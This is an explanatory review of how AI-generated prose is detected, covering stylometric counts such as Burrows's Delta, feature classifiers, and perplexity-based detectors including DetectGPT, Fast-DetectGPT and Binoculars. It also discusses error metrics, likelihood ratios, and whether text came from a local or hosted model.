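# Detecting AI-Generated Text and Code by Style: What It Can Show About the Author, the Model and Where the Model Ran

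## What a detector is asked, and what it has to work with

Stylometry is the measurement of style in prose or computer code to infer who or what produced it. Practitioners count features of a text, such as its most common short words, and compare the counts with those from writing of known origin. Literary scholars developed the statistical side of the field, and forensic linguists brought questions of authorship into court. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) recounts how twelve words and phrases, including "at any rate" and "presumably", tied the Unabomber's manifesto to other writings by Ted Kaczynski. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have applied these methods, and newer ones from machine learning, to the output of large language models.

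A detector is any method that takes a sample of text or code and returns a judgement or score about its origin. Some detectors are formulas, and others are neural networks trained for the task. By late 2026, a general-purpose chatbot with a suitable prompt can also serve as a detector. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Google's Gemini 4 Carbon single documents and prompted it to judge who had written them. Gemini caught 97% of the fully machine-written documents, the same share as the commercial detector Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged about one in ten thousand English texts written by humans.

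### Four questions

People who put a text through a detector may want to know whether a machine wrote it, which model was used, how much of the text comes from editing, or whether the model ran on the user's own hardware or a provider's servers. These questions are easy to confuse, but a detector can work very well for one and be useless for another.

To tell machine-written text from human text, a detector needs a pattern that machine-written texts share and human texts mostly lack. Looking for one requires only examples of both kinds of text.

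Naming the model requires samples from each candidate. The answer can be the lab, the model family or the exact version. The problem is closed-set if the true source is certain to be among the candidates, and open-set if it may not be. Desai and colleagues gave their models no list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still named the right lab for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of texts from eight other labs.

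Before researchers can measure AI use in edited text, they have to decide what counts as AI-written. Desai and colleagues treat a document's ideas and prose separately, since a person and a model can each write up the other's ideas. They count a human text as AI prose once a model has edited it, however lightly, and in one of their datasets the lightest edits change a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a threshold of editing. Because the two definitions give different labels to the same documents, Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on them. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, prefer a few distinct classes that separate surface polishing from changes to the structure of an argument. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, doubt that a score can measure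 how much of a text is human. They examined a method that estimates the human share from how well a person's prompt predicts the final text, and the same articles averaged 85% or 15% human depending on which prompt was on record. Amin, Lu and Yin conclude that one needs evidence of how the text was produced.

Research on authorship has mostly not addressed where the model ran. Mikros lists the typical questions in forensic cases, from "Is this AI-generated?" to the degree of AI involvement, and *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (2024) divides the field into four problems, but neither list includes location. Location matters, for example, to a hospital that forbids its staff to send patient data to outside services.

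### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the most likely tokens after "So long and thanks for" are "all" at 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. Software then samples a token, picking one at random in proportion to these probabilities, and adds it to the text. These two steps repeat until the text is complete (Bryn Mawr lecture slides, 2025). The probability of a whole passage is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

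Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, the four numbers above become roughly 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02, so the text is more predictable. At T = 2, they become 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, and unusual words come up more often. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing "all" approaches one. Not every user can change the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it and two related settings that cut off unlikely tokens.

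The text so far usually includes a system prompt, which the company offering the model places before the conversation. It contains standing instructions about tone, format and forbidden topics, and changing it shifts all the later probabilities.

A detector has only the finished sample, without the prompt, the system prompt, the temperature or the model's probabilities. The sample is one series of draws from those probabilities, and the same request a minute later would have produced a different one. A model's style is therefore a set of tendencies, which show more clearly in a long sample than in a short one.

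### Open and closed weights

The probabilities come from the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) uses "open-weight" for models whose parameters anyone can download, modify and fine-tune (train further on new examples). Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that such models range from under 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion parameters. Their developers do not necessarily release the training data or the source code. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the parameters, and customers normally use the model through a hosted service. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed models by four months on average since January.

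Open-weight and closed models change differently over time, which matters to anyone trying to identify the model behind a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a developer cannot recall open weights after release or make users adopt a fix, whereas the host of a closed model can change it for everyone at once. An old open-weight model may therefore keep producing text for years, in copies that other people have altered.

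Some of those copies become products under another name. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes how its engineers started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, and trained it further, first on a large body of mostly code and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful work. Cursor didn't mention Kimi at launch and confirmed the connection after users spotted references to it, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor executive said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to make the final one. It would therefore be hard to call a detector simply right or wrong if it attributed Composer's code to Kimi.

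### Local and hosted use

Local use means running a model on hardware the user controls, while hosted use means sending prompts to a model on someone else's servers. Some models can run locally on a laptop. In *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, Migdał (2026) ran an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters on a MacBook. A gaming PC can also be enough. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks* (2026) describes a workflow run entirely on a desktop with one graphics card (GPU), using quantised models, which take up less memory because their parameters are stored at lower precision. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single card of that type could run models equal to the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, though the gap may be somewhat longer in real use because small models are more often tuned to benchmarks.

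Running a model on a company's or university's own server is also local use, at least from the institution's side. *Agentic coding without the cloud (2026)* describes open-weight models on institutional hardware that prepared research data without sending any of it to an outside service. An employee who uses such a model through a web page may well not know whether it runs locally.

Rented hardware is harder to classify as local or hosted. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) describes models "hosted locally, on either institutional hardware or the cloud", which is a very broad use of "locally". Someone who rents a GPU in a data centre chooses the weights, software and temperature, just as a laptop owner does, but another company owns the machine. If the test is who controls the hardware, this is closer to hosted use, even though no AI provider receives the prompts.

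Commercial services also run open-weight models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that companies let users generate text from these models cheaply, without having to run the models, and Epoch AI's index lists Kimi K2.5 both under Moonshot's own name and as served by a separate firm, Fireworks. Vercel, a web-hosting company, operates a gateway that passes requests on to many hosted models. Gillin reports that the open-weight share of its traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, while Vercel itself put the share at 36% in July. These figures show that open-weight models are often hosted rather than run locally, but they leave out everything people run at home, so they cannot give the ratio of local to hosted use.

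Text from a closed-weight model does not always come from the developer's servers. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes a product that runs Gemini on a customer's own machines and local network. Google certifies the hardware and manages the software, and the model runs inside protected virtual machines. In April 2026 Google Cloud added its latest Gemini Flash models in preview. It already supported customers whose systems have no outside connection.

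### What else an examiner may hold

An examiner with just the finished sample can only measure its style and compare it with other samples. An auditor who can send prompts to the suspect system has much more to work with, because they can choose the prompts, repeat them hundreds of times and compare the spread of answers with that from a reference copy of the model.

Some generators can favour certain tokens according to a hidden rule, which leaves a watermark in the text. In the scheme that Mikros describes, anyone with the secret key can test whether the favoured "green list" tokens appear too often. A provider or an employer with usage records may not need statistics at all, because they can search the logs for the passage. Mikros also argues that if courts or journals enforced rules requiring people to disclose AI help, the examiner's work would shift from detection to verification, which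 is usually easier.

### Counting mistakes

Suppose a detector goes through 1,500 texts of known origin, with these (invented) results.

| | Flagged as machine-written | Passed as human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Human-written | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of machine-written texts that it catches, here 450 in 500, or 90%. A detector that flagged every text would have perfect recall, so recall needs to be reported with the false-positive rate. Desai and colleagues report recall at a fixed false-positive rate of 1%.

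Most detectors return a score, and the counts in the table depend on where the user sets the cut-off. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a single cut-off. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible cut-off, and the area under it equals the chance that a random machine-written text scores higher than a random human one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A high AUROC can hide poor performance at low false-positive rates. If every machine-written text scores below a tenth of human texts and above the rest, the AUROC is 0.9, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the detector catches nothing.

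Macro-F1 is more common where there are several possible answers, such as which model wrote a text. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are machine-written (450 of 460 in the table), and F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. F1 is 0.94 for the machine-written class and 0.97 for the human class, and macro-F1 is their plain average, 0.95. Each class counts equally, so neglecting one lowers the score sharply. A detector that labeled all 1,500 texts human would be 67% accurate but have a macro-F1 of 0.40.

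All such figures describe only the texts they were measured on. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the 9,687 human documents that Desai and colleagues used to measure false positives, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 10,000. Those documents were all in English, and the researchers had removed doubtful ones. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 newer news articles that Pangram had labelled human, which is fifty times its earlier rate. Some of those articles may be machine-written, and nobody can check.

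### The likelihood ratio

Error rates describe a detector's performance over many texts. For a single text, forensic scientists use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one account of the text's origin is true, divided by its probability if a rival account is true. The detector in the table flags 90% of machine-written texts and 1% of human ones, so the verdict "flagged" has a ratio of 90 in favour of a machine. The verdict "passed" has a ratio of 0.10 divided by 0.99, or about one tenth, which favours a human author by a factor of roughly ten. A ratio of 1 favours neither account.

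*Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) explains that the odds of a hypothesis after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For machine authorship, the odds beforehand depend on how common machine-written text is wherever the sample came from, so the ratio alone does not give the probability that a machine wrote the text. Each ratio also compares only one pair of hypotheses, so the same text can favour "machine" over "human" by thousands to one and "Claude" over "GPT" by two to one. If the same weights give a sentence the same probability on a laptop and in a data centre, the ratio between those two origins is 1, however long the sentence is.

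A raw score of 0.97 from a detector is neither a likelihood ratio nor a 97% probability. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) compares the same problem in human authorship work to a weather forecast. If it rains on only 60% of the days with a "70% chance of rain", the forecasts may still rank the days correctly, but the 70% is wrong. The usual remedy is calibration. The analyst uses scores from texts of known origin to fit a straight line that converts a score into the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, then applies the line to the disputed text's score. The known texts should resemble the disputed one in genre and language, but there is no settled standard for how closely, so the expert has to decide, and the opposing expert can contest the decision.

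## Counting features of style in prose

Stylometry's basic method of counting features and comparing the counts is much older than language models. In the 1960s the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used it on the *Federalist Papers*, essays that three American founders published under one pseudonym. According to *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026), they found that an author's use of very common grammatical words stays consistent across topics. Researchers now use similar counts to look for patterns that language models share.

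### What to count

These grammatical words, or function words, include articles, prepositions, pronouns and conjunctions. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) explains that writers choose them without much thought and that they reveal little about a text's subject. The line between function words and other words is partly a matter of judgement. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025), which compares ChatGPT's texts with student essays and Wikipedia entries, uses the 27 most frequent words in its corpus. Content words start to appear soon afterwards, with "life" at number 30.

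Analysts can also count units smaller or larger than a word. A character n-gram is a run of n characters, so "the cat" contains the three-character runs "the", "he " and "e c", among others. Counting these runs captures word endings, spelling and punctuation. A part-of-speech n-gram is a run of word classes, such as adjective, noun, conjunction, noun, whatever the words are. Other common features are the rate of each punctuation mark, the average sentence length and how much that length varies.

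The usual measure of vocabulary richness is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer and words begin to repeat, so it is only useful for comparing texts of similar length.

### Burrows's Delta

Raw word counts are hard to combine because some words are much more common than others. If "the" makes up 6% of a text and "but" half a percent, differences in the frequency of "the" will dominate a direct comparison. In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows proposed a measure, Delta, that puts all the words on the same scale.

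The analyst first works out each word's average rate in a set of reference texts, and its standard deviation, which is the typical spread around that average. The word's z-score in a sample is its rate there minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. Delta is the mean absolute difference between the z-scores of two samples:

Delta(A, B) = ( |z₁(A) − z₁(B)| + … + |zₙ(A) − zₙ(B)| ) / n

Two invented samples have 200 words each. Sample A contains "the" 14 times, "of" 8 times and "but" once. Sample B contains them 10, 4 and 2 times. The rates below are per 100 words, and the reference figures are also invented.

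| Word | Reference average | Standard deviation | Rate in A | Rate in B | z in A | z in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2.0 |
| of | 3.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 | +1.25 | −1.25 | 2.5 |
| but | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | +2.00 | 2.0 |

The differences add up to 6.5, and dividing by three gives a Delta of 2.17. This number means little by itself. The analyst computes Delta between a disputed text and samples from each candidate, and the smallest value points to the most likely source. Real studies count hundreds of different words, partly because a small change in the text can shift a result based on only three. If sample B had one fewer "but", Delta would drop to 1.5.

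Later versions of Delta compare the z-scores in other ways, such as by cosine distance. Mikros cites research by Evert and colleagues, who proposed that authors differ in their overall pattern of overused and underused words, and that the size of each deviation matters less. Cosine distance suits this idea because it treats each sample's z-scores as an arrow and depends only on the angle between the two arrows. It ranges from 0 if they point the same way to 2 if they point in opposite directions. For samples A and B it is 1.62.

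### Delta on machine-written diaries

*Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta* (Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya, 2025) tests several versions of Delta on 11 collections of Russian diary entries. Three are real: the diaries of the writer Mikhail Prishvin, entries by twenty randomly chosen authors, and work diaries by more than a hundred people. Four models, including GPT-3.5, each produced one collection by imitating Prishvin after seeing two of his entries. The last four came from the open-weight model Mistral 7B after fine-tuning on the real diaries.

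Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya cut each collection to 6,000 tokens, computed the distances between collections from the 1,000 most frequent words or word sequences, and had an algorithm group the collections by distance. The Adjusted Rand Index measures how well the groups match the true labels, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. Burrows's original distance measure scored 0.53. It isolated the imitations by the four prompted models but could not separate Prishvin from a model fine-tuned on his diaries, even though that model's text was poor and sometimes nonsensical. Cosine distance scored 0.12 on single words but 0.70 on three-word sequences (trigrams). Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya think trigrams work better because they capture connecting phrases, such as the Russian for "about the fact that", which models have trouble using as people do.

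A neural classifier scored 0.28, but it had to sort individual texts, while Delta had 6,000 tokens from each source. With only 11 collections, moving one to another group also changes the score considerably. In a second test, on Russian texts from thirteen other models, Delta separated human from machine writing and placed related models near each other, but again only after the researchers had merged all the texts from each source into one.

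### Letting a classifier weigh the features

Delta treats every word as equally informative. An algorithm trained on enough labelled examples can learn which features to rely on, and may then need much less text. *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples* (Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues, 2025) used samples of about ten sentences. The study took the openings of 2,424 Wikipedia articles and had six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Llama 3, Orca and Falcon) describe the same subjects in ten sentences. Samples averaged between 144 and 249 tokens, depending on the source.

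They described each sample in two ways, once with 196 ready-made measures of grammar and vocabulary and once with the frequencies of 3,000 items such as words, word classes and grammatical relations. Their classifier, LightGBM, builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. No subject appeared in both the training and the test data.

With the 3,000 frequencies, the classifier distinguished Wikipedia from GPT-4 with 98% accuracy and from each of the other models with at least 99%. With the 196 measures, accuracy ranged from 94% for GPT-4 to 99% for Llama 2 and Orca. GPT-4 overused words such as "significant", "notable" and "despite", and its grammar varied less from sample to sample. Wikipedia had more dates and proper names.

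Recall stayed above 98% after other software had paraphrased the machine texts, but fell to 88% for GPT-4 when the training data included no GPT-4 text. The classifier did much worse on new kinds of writing. On a public benchmark that trains detectors on tweets, how-to articles and legal documents and tests them on reviews and news, the frequency features had a macro-F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.66 for a simple baseline. The 98% figure therefore applies to English encyclopedia entries from models included in the classifier's training data.

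### Grammar and rhetoric

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, described the habits in more detail. They collected thousands of English texts, from novels to podcast transcripts, gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each and had them write the next 500 in the same style. They then compared each continuation with the author's own, using 66 features from the linguist Douglas Biber's work on how kinds of writing differ.

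GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "the minister resigned, citing poor health", about five times as often as the human authors. It used nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", twice as often, and the passive voice without a named agent half as often. "Camaraderie" and "tapestry" appeared at more than 100 times the human rate.

Classifiers based on these features distinguished human texts from any one model's with 93–98% accuracy. A single classifier covering humans and all six models attributed 9.8% of the human texts to a model, which is far too many for a tool used to accuse people. Accuracy also dropped sharply on abstracts of scientific preprints.

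Later studies have found similar stylistic patterns in more models. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, tested 16 models on Biber's scales and found that most of the models shifted texts in the same directions, for example toward denser information. Newer and larger models were not reliably closer to human style. Temperature had no systematic effect, but replacing a short system prompt with ChatGPT's long one changed GPT-3.5's style considerably.

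Some features have reversed, though. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared news paragraphs by two generations of models with paragraphs from the *New York Times*. Human sentences averaged about 22 tokens in both periods. The 2023 models averaged 18 to 19 and the newer ones 26 to 30, so a detector that treated short sentences as a sign of machine writing would now be wrong. Only the newer models had instruction training, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from their being newer.

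### Why machine prose differs

A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then usually train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Meta released Llama 3 in both forms, so Reinhart and colleagues could compare them. The base versions used most features at roughly human rates, and the instruction-trained versions moved away from those rates. A Llama base model also came closest to human style in Milička and colleagues' English tests, and *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, 2024) found chat-tuned models easier to detect. It's therefore well established, at least for Llama, that the later training causes much of the difference from human style.

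It is less certain which part of that training is responsible. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) has the most direct evidence. Models trained on human feedback used certain words considerably more than models trained without it, and human evaluators preferred texts that contained more of those words. One guess is that evaluators skim unfamiliar text and take such words as a sign of quality. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) extends the explanation to the overused construction "not X but Y", and acknowledges that this is an inference.

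Gude and colleagues found that newer models avoid names, dates and measurements. They suspect that models learn this from training against factual errors. This would explain prose that is smooth and vague, but they did not test the idea.

### Topic, genre and length

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained four classifiers on 30 features. On a collection of essays, news and fiction, the best had an F1 of 0.97, but the four still flagged 6–11% of the human texts as machine-written. On a second collection, with more varied sources and models, their F1 fell to between 0.67 and 0.77. One reason is that some features reversed between the collections. The type-token ratio was higher for machine texts in the first (0.59 against 0.56) and for human texts in the second (0.63 against 0.61). A classifier learns whatever separates the human and machine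 texts in its training collection, and some of those differences come from the texts' sources.

Genre can make detection harder even when training and test texts match. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 98.6% on stories. On academic abstracts, accuracy ranged from 84% to nearly 100%, depending on the model.

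Short texts are difficult because chance has a large effect on their word counts. A word that makes up half a percent of someone's prose will appear about once per 200 words on average, but a given 200-word sample will often contain it twice or not at all. In 5,000 words it should appear 25 times, give or take five. Using thousands of features helps, as Przystalski and colleagues found with ten-sentence samples, but only if the training texts closely resemble the disputed one.

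### Second-language writers

People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, and some detectors associate both with machines. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector, has reported that its own detector's false-positive rates for native and non-native writers differ significantly only below 300 words, the minimum length it recommends.

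*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) isolates the effect of wording by comparing non-native writers' manuscripts with versions that professional editors had polished. The researchers ran 13 detectors on the 135,389 pairs. None was a feature-counting classifier, but they react to some of the same qualities of a text. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, their false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, though much of this spread may come from using one cut-off for every detector. The effect of editing is more informative, because the author and content stayed the same. Editing lowered MAGE's false-positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%.

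### Styles that change

Developers change their models' style, sometimes quickly. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 used 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words even when told not to, while the later GPT-5.4 used 0.29. Claude Opus 4.6 was down to 0.19, and Llama models used none. Models released around the same time can also differ in how human their writing seems. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models imitated people's reviews. Gemini 3 Pro's imitations were closest to the human reviews overall, and GPT-5.2's and DeepSeek 3.2's were further away. An analyst therefore needs recent samples from the models in question.

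Human writing is changing too. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) found that all six of the Biber features it associates with model prose had become more common in students' reports. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that research abstracts by writers with different native languages have moved closer to American English. Models certainly wrote or edited some of this text, but people may also be picking up the style. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an analysis of 22 million words of unscripted podcasts, which found that speakers had also moved toward models' vocabulary.

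Markers can also fade. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (Hubarava and Ineichen, 2026) found that some words became more common in preprints after 2022 and then declined, while others kept rising. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites researchers who found a similar pattern in words associated with ChatGPT and attributed it partly to people editing them out. The best-known markers are likely to be the least reliable, since writers who want to hide their use of AI know to remove them.

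### Many texts and one text

Features of style are better evidence about the average of many texts than about any single text. Suppose that human texts average 10 uses of some construction, with a standard deviation of 5, and that machine texts average 12 with the same spread. If both follow a bell curve, a cut-off at 11 misjudges about 42% of individual texts, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. But the average of 400 texts has a standard error of only 0.25, so a gap of 2 is easy to detect.

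Combining many features reduces the overlap for a single text, but the false-positive rates that Pudasaini and colleagues measured are still high compared with Pangram's.

Even one feature can be informative when it is counted across a whole literature. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Kobak and colleagues searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts for words that had suddenly become more common. They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024, but did not identify which ones. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) applied Delta to 44 years of papers from a computing conference. It found that style changed unusually little from year to year in the recent period, but changed more from 2016 to 2026 than over any other ten years.

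*Em-ergence of the em-dash* (Czuma, 2026) checked the discussion sections of 69,632 medical preprints. The share with at least one em dash was 4.23% before ChatGPT's release and 11.58% afterwards, while a comparison of two periods before the release found almost no change. The increase is strong evidence that writing in the literature changed, but an em dash is much weaker evidence about how a single preprint was written. If human habits stayed the same, more than a third of the later preprints with an em dash would have had one anyway, and looking for em dashes would miss any AI-written text in the 88% of later preprints that had none.

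## Scoring text by how predictable it is to a language model

An examiner can run a whole text through a language model to see how probable each token is, given the ones before it. Zero-shot detectors turn those probabilities into a score, on the assumption that language models pick likely tokens more consistently than people do. They need no training on labelled human and machine texts, but someone still has to set a cut-off, usually by scoring a set of human texts.

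### Log-probability and perplexity

Multiplying the probabilities of a passage's tokens soon gives a tiny number, so analysts add up their logarithms instead, and the total is the passage's log-probability. It is always negative, and it is closer to zero for predictable text. Longer passages have lower totals, so comparing texts of different lengths requires the average per token. Perplexity reverses the sign of that average and undoes the logarithm:

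perplexity(x) = exp( −[log p(x₁) + … + log p(xₙ)] / n )

Suppose a model assigns these invented probabilities to "The train was late again".

| Token | Probability, given the earlier tokens | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| train | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| was | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| late | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| again | 0.10 | −2.30 |

The sentence's log-probability is about −12.0, the average per token is −2.40, and the perplexity is 11.1. Predicting this sentence is about as hard as picking the right token from 11 equally likely ones at every step. If the writer had used "purple", with a probability of 0.0001, instead of "late", and the other tokens' probabilities had stayed the same, the perplexity would be 44.

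The simplest zero-shot detector flags any text with low perplexity. But perplexity depends on the subject as well as the writer, and the three best-known methods all try to correct for this.

### DetectGPT

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compared each passage with slightly altered versions of itself. Their program hides random pairs of words until 15% of the passage is missing, and a second model, T5, fills the gaps. After doing this about 100 times, the program computes the drop in log-probability:

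d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(rewrites of x)

The rewrites have the same subject as the original, so subtracting their average log-probability from the original's removes much of the subject's effect. If the sentence above has a log-probability of −12.0 and its rewrites average −12.9, the difference, d, is 0.9. Text written by a model tends to sit near a local peak of that model's probabilities, so most small changes make it less likely. People don't choose words for their probability, so changes to human text can raise or lower it. Mitchell and colleagues show that d approximates the curvature of the log-probability around the passage, or how sharply it falls as the wording changes. Because the rewrites' log-probabilities vary more for some passages than others, they also divide d by the standard deviation of those log-probabilities, which raised the AUROC by about 0.02.

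DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.97 on news articles from five models with up to 20 billion parameters, compared with 0.83 for plain log-probability. In these tests, each model scored the articles it had generated.

### Fast-DetectGPT

Scoring 100 rewrites of every passage is slow. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, replaced the rewrites with alternative tokens at each position, leaving the preceding words as they were. A single pass through the model gives the probabilities of all the alternatives, which cut the computing time in one test from 22 hours to 4 minutes. The score is called conditional probability curvature:

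d(x) = ( log p(x) − μ ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability the passage would have if the software drew a fresh token at every position. Subtracting μ adjusts for how predictable each context is, and dividing by σ puts passages on a common scale.

In the earlier example, the next token after "So long and thanks for" was "all" (0.44), "the" (0.33), "your" (0.15) or "that" (0.08). If these are the only options, the log-probability of a draw averages −1.21 with a standard deviation of 0.53. Measured in standard deviations from the average, "all" scores +0.74 and "that" scores −2.48. Over a whole passage, the differences from the average add up, while the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the length, so a steady preference for likely tokens becomes clearer as a text gets longer.

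In the original tests, machine texts typically scored about 3 and human texts about 0. The AUROC was 0.99 when the scoring model had also written the text. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose probabilities were unavailable, Bao, Zhao and colleagues used two small open-weight models as substitutes and obtained an AUROC of 0.93. DetectGPT's AUROCs on the same tests were 0.96 and 0.72, respectively.

### Binoculars

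*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) uses an example to show why the missing prompt is a problem for detectors. Someone asks GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is predictable to a model given the request, but a detector has only the answer, in which "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are a very unlikely pair. The text therefore has high perplexity, which makes it look human-written.

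Binoculars divides the text's log-perplexity by a baseline from two closely related models, a scoring model S and a reference model R:

B(x) = average of −log S(actual token) / average of −[ R(v₁) log S(v₁) + R(v₂) log S(v₂) + … ]

The bracketed term covers every token v that could come next. The denominator, log cross-perplexity, is the log-perplexity expected if R chose the tokens and S scored them. A strange context raises both the numerator and the denominator, so machine text should have a low ratio even when its subject is odd, while human text should have a ratio near 1. Hans and colleagues used two versions of the open-weight model Falcon-7B, with a cut-off of 0.901. The capybara text had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for human writing, but its Binoculars score was 0.73, clearly on the machine side of the cut-off.

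Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both compare the predictability of the actual tokens with the predictability expected if a model had picked them. Fast-DetectGPT subtracts the expected value, and Binoculars divides by it. In its original evaluation, Binoculars caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts while flagging one human text in 10,000.

### Results on current models

These scores have worked poorly on newer models. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested detectors on abstracts published before ChatGPT and rewritten by 23 model versions released between June 2023 and August 2026. With each detector's cut-off set to flag 1% of human abstracts, Fast-DetectGPT caught a median of 4.3% of the rewrites and Binoculars 2.5%. The highest rate for either was 30.3%, by Binoculars on Llama 4 Maverick.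 For nine versions, including GPT-5.5, Binoculars flagged fewer than 1% of the rewrites, so it was more likely to flag a human abstract than one rewritten by those models.

This test is hard because the rewrites keep a human author's content and scientific abstracts are formulaic. *SPADE* (Jiang, Schwab and Li, 2026) used more varied texts from two public benchmarks, EvoBench and RAID. At a 5% false-positive rate, the two detectors caught between 25% and 37% of machine texts on average. Plain log-probability had a higher AUROC than either detector on both benchmarks, but it caught only 8% of the machine texts in RAID at that false-positive rate.

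Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable recent figures in *Once a Response, Always a Response*. They scored texts with two versions of Llama 3 8B. Their three benchmarks date from 2024 and 2025, so the machine texts come from older models.

| Test | Scoring model | Fast-DetectGPT, AUROC | Binoculars, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao, Ren and colleagues, three benchmarks | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 | 0.90 |
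| Jiang and colleagues, EvoBench | Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Jiang and colleagues, RAID | Qwen3-8B | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Nakajima and Mizuno, rewritten abstracts (median) | GPT-Neo 2.7B or Falcon-7B | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The scoring model seems to matter a lot. Both teams that used RAID tested Binoculars, which had an AUROC of 0.84 with Llama as the scoring model and 0.72 with Qwen. But Jiang and colleagues used texts from only seven of RAID's eleven models, which may explain part of the gap.

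### Why the scores go wrong

The methods work best when the scoring model is also the model that wrote the text. Mitchell and colleagues tried all nine pairings of three small models, and accuracy fell when the scoring and writing models differed. An examiner cannot run a closed-weight model on a disputed text, and so has to substitute an open-weight one. Nakajima and Mizuno's substitutes date from 2021 and 2023, and may be too old to resemble models from 2026. Bao, Zhao and colleagues suggested that providers could offer the curvature score as part of their services. If an open-weight model wrote the text, the examiner can download that model and score the text with it, but first has to guess which model it was, and the writer may have used an altered copy.

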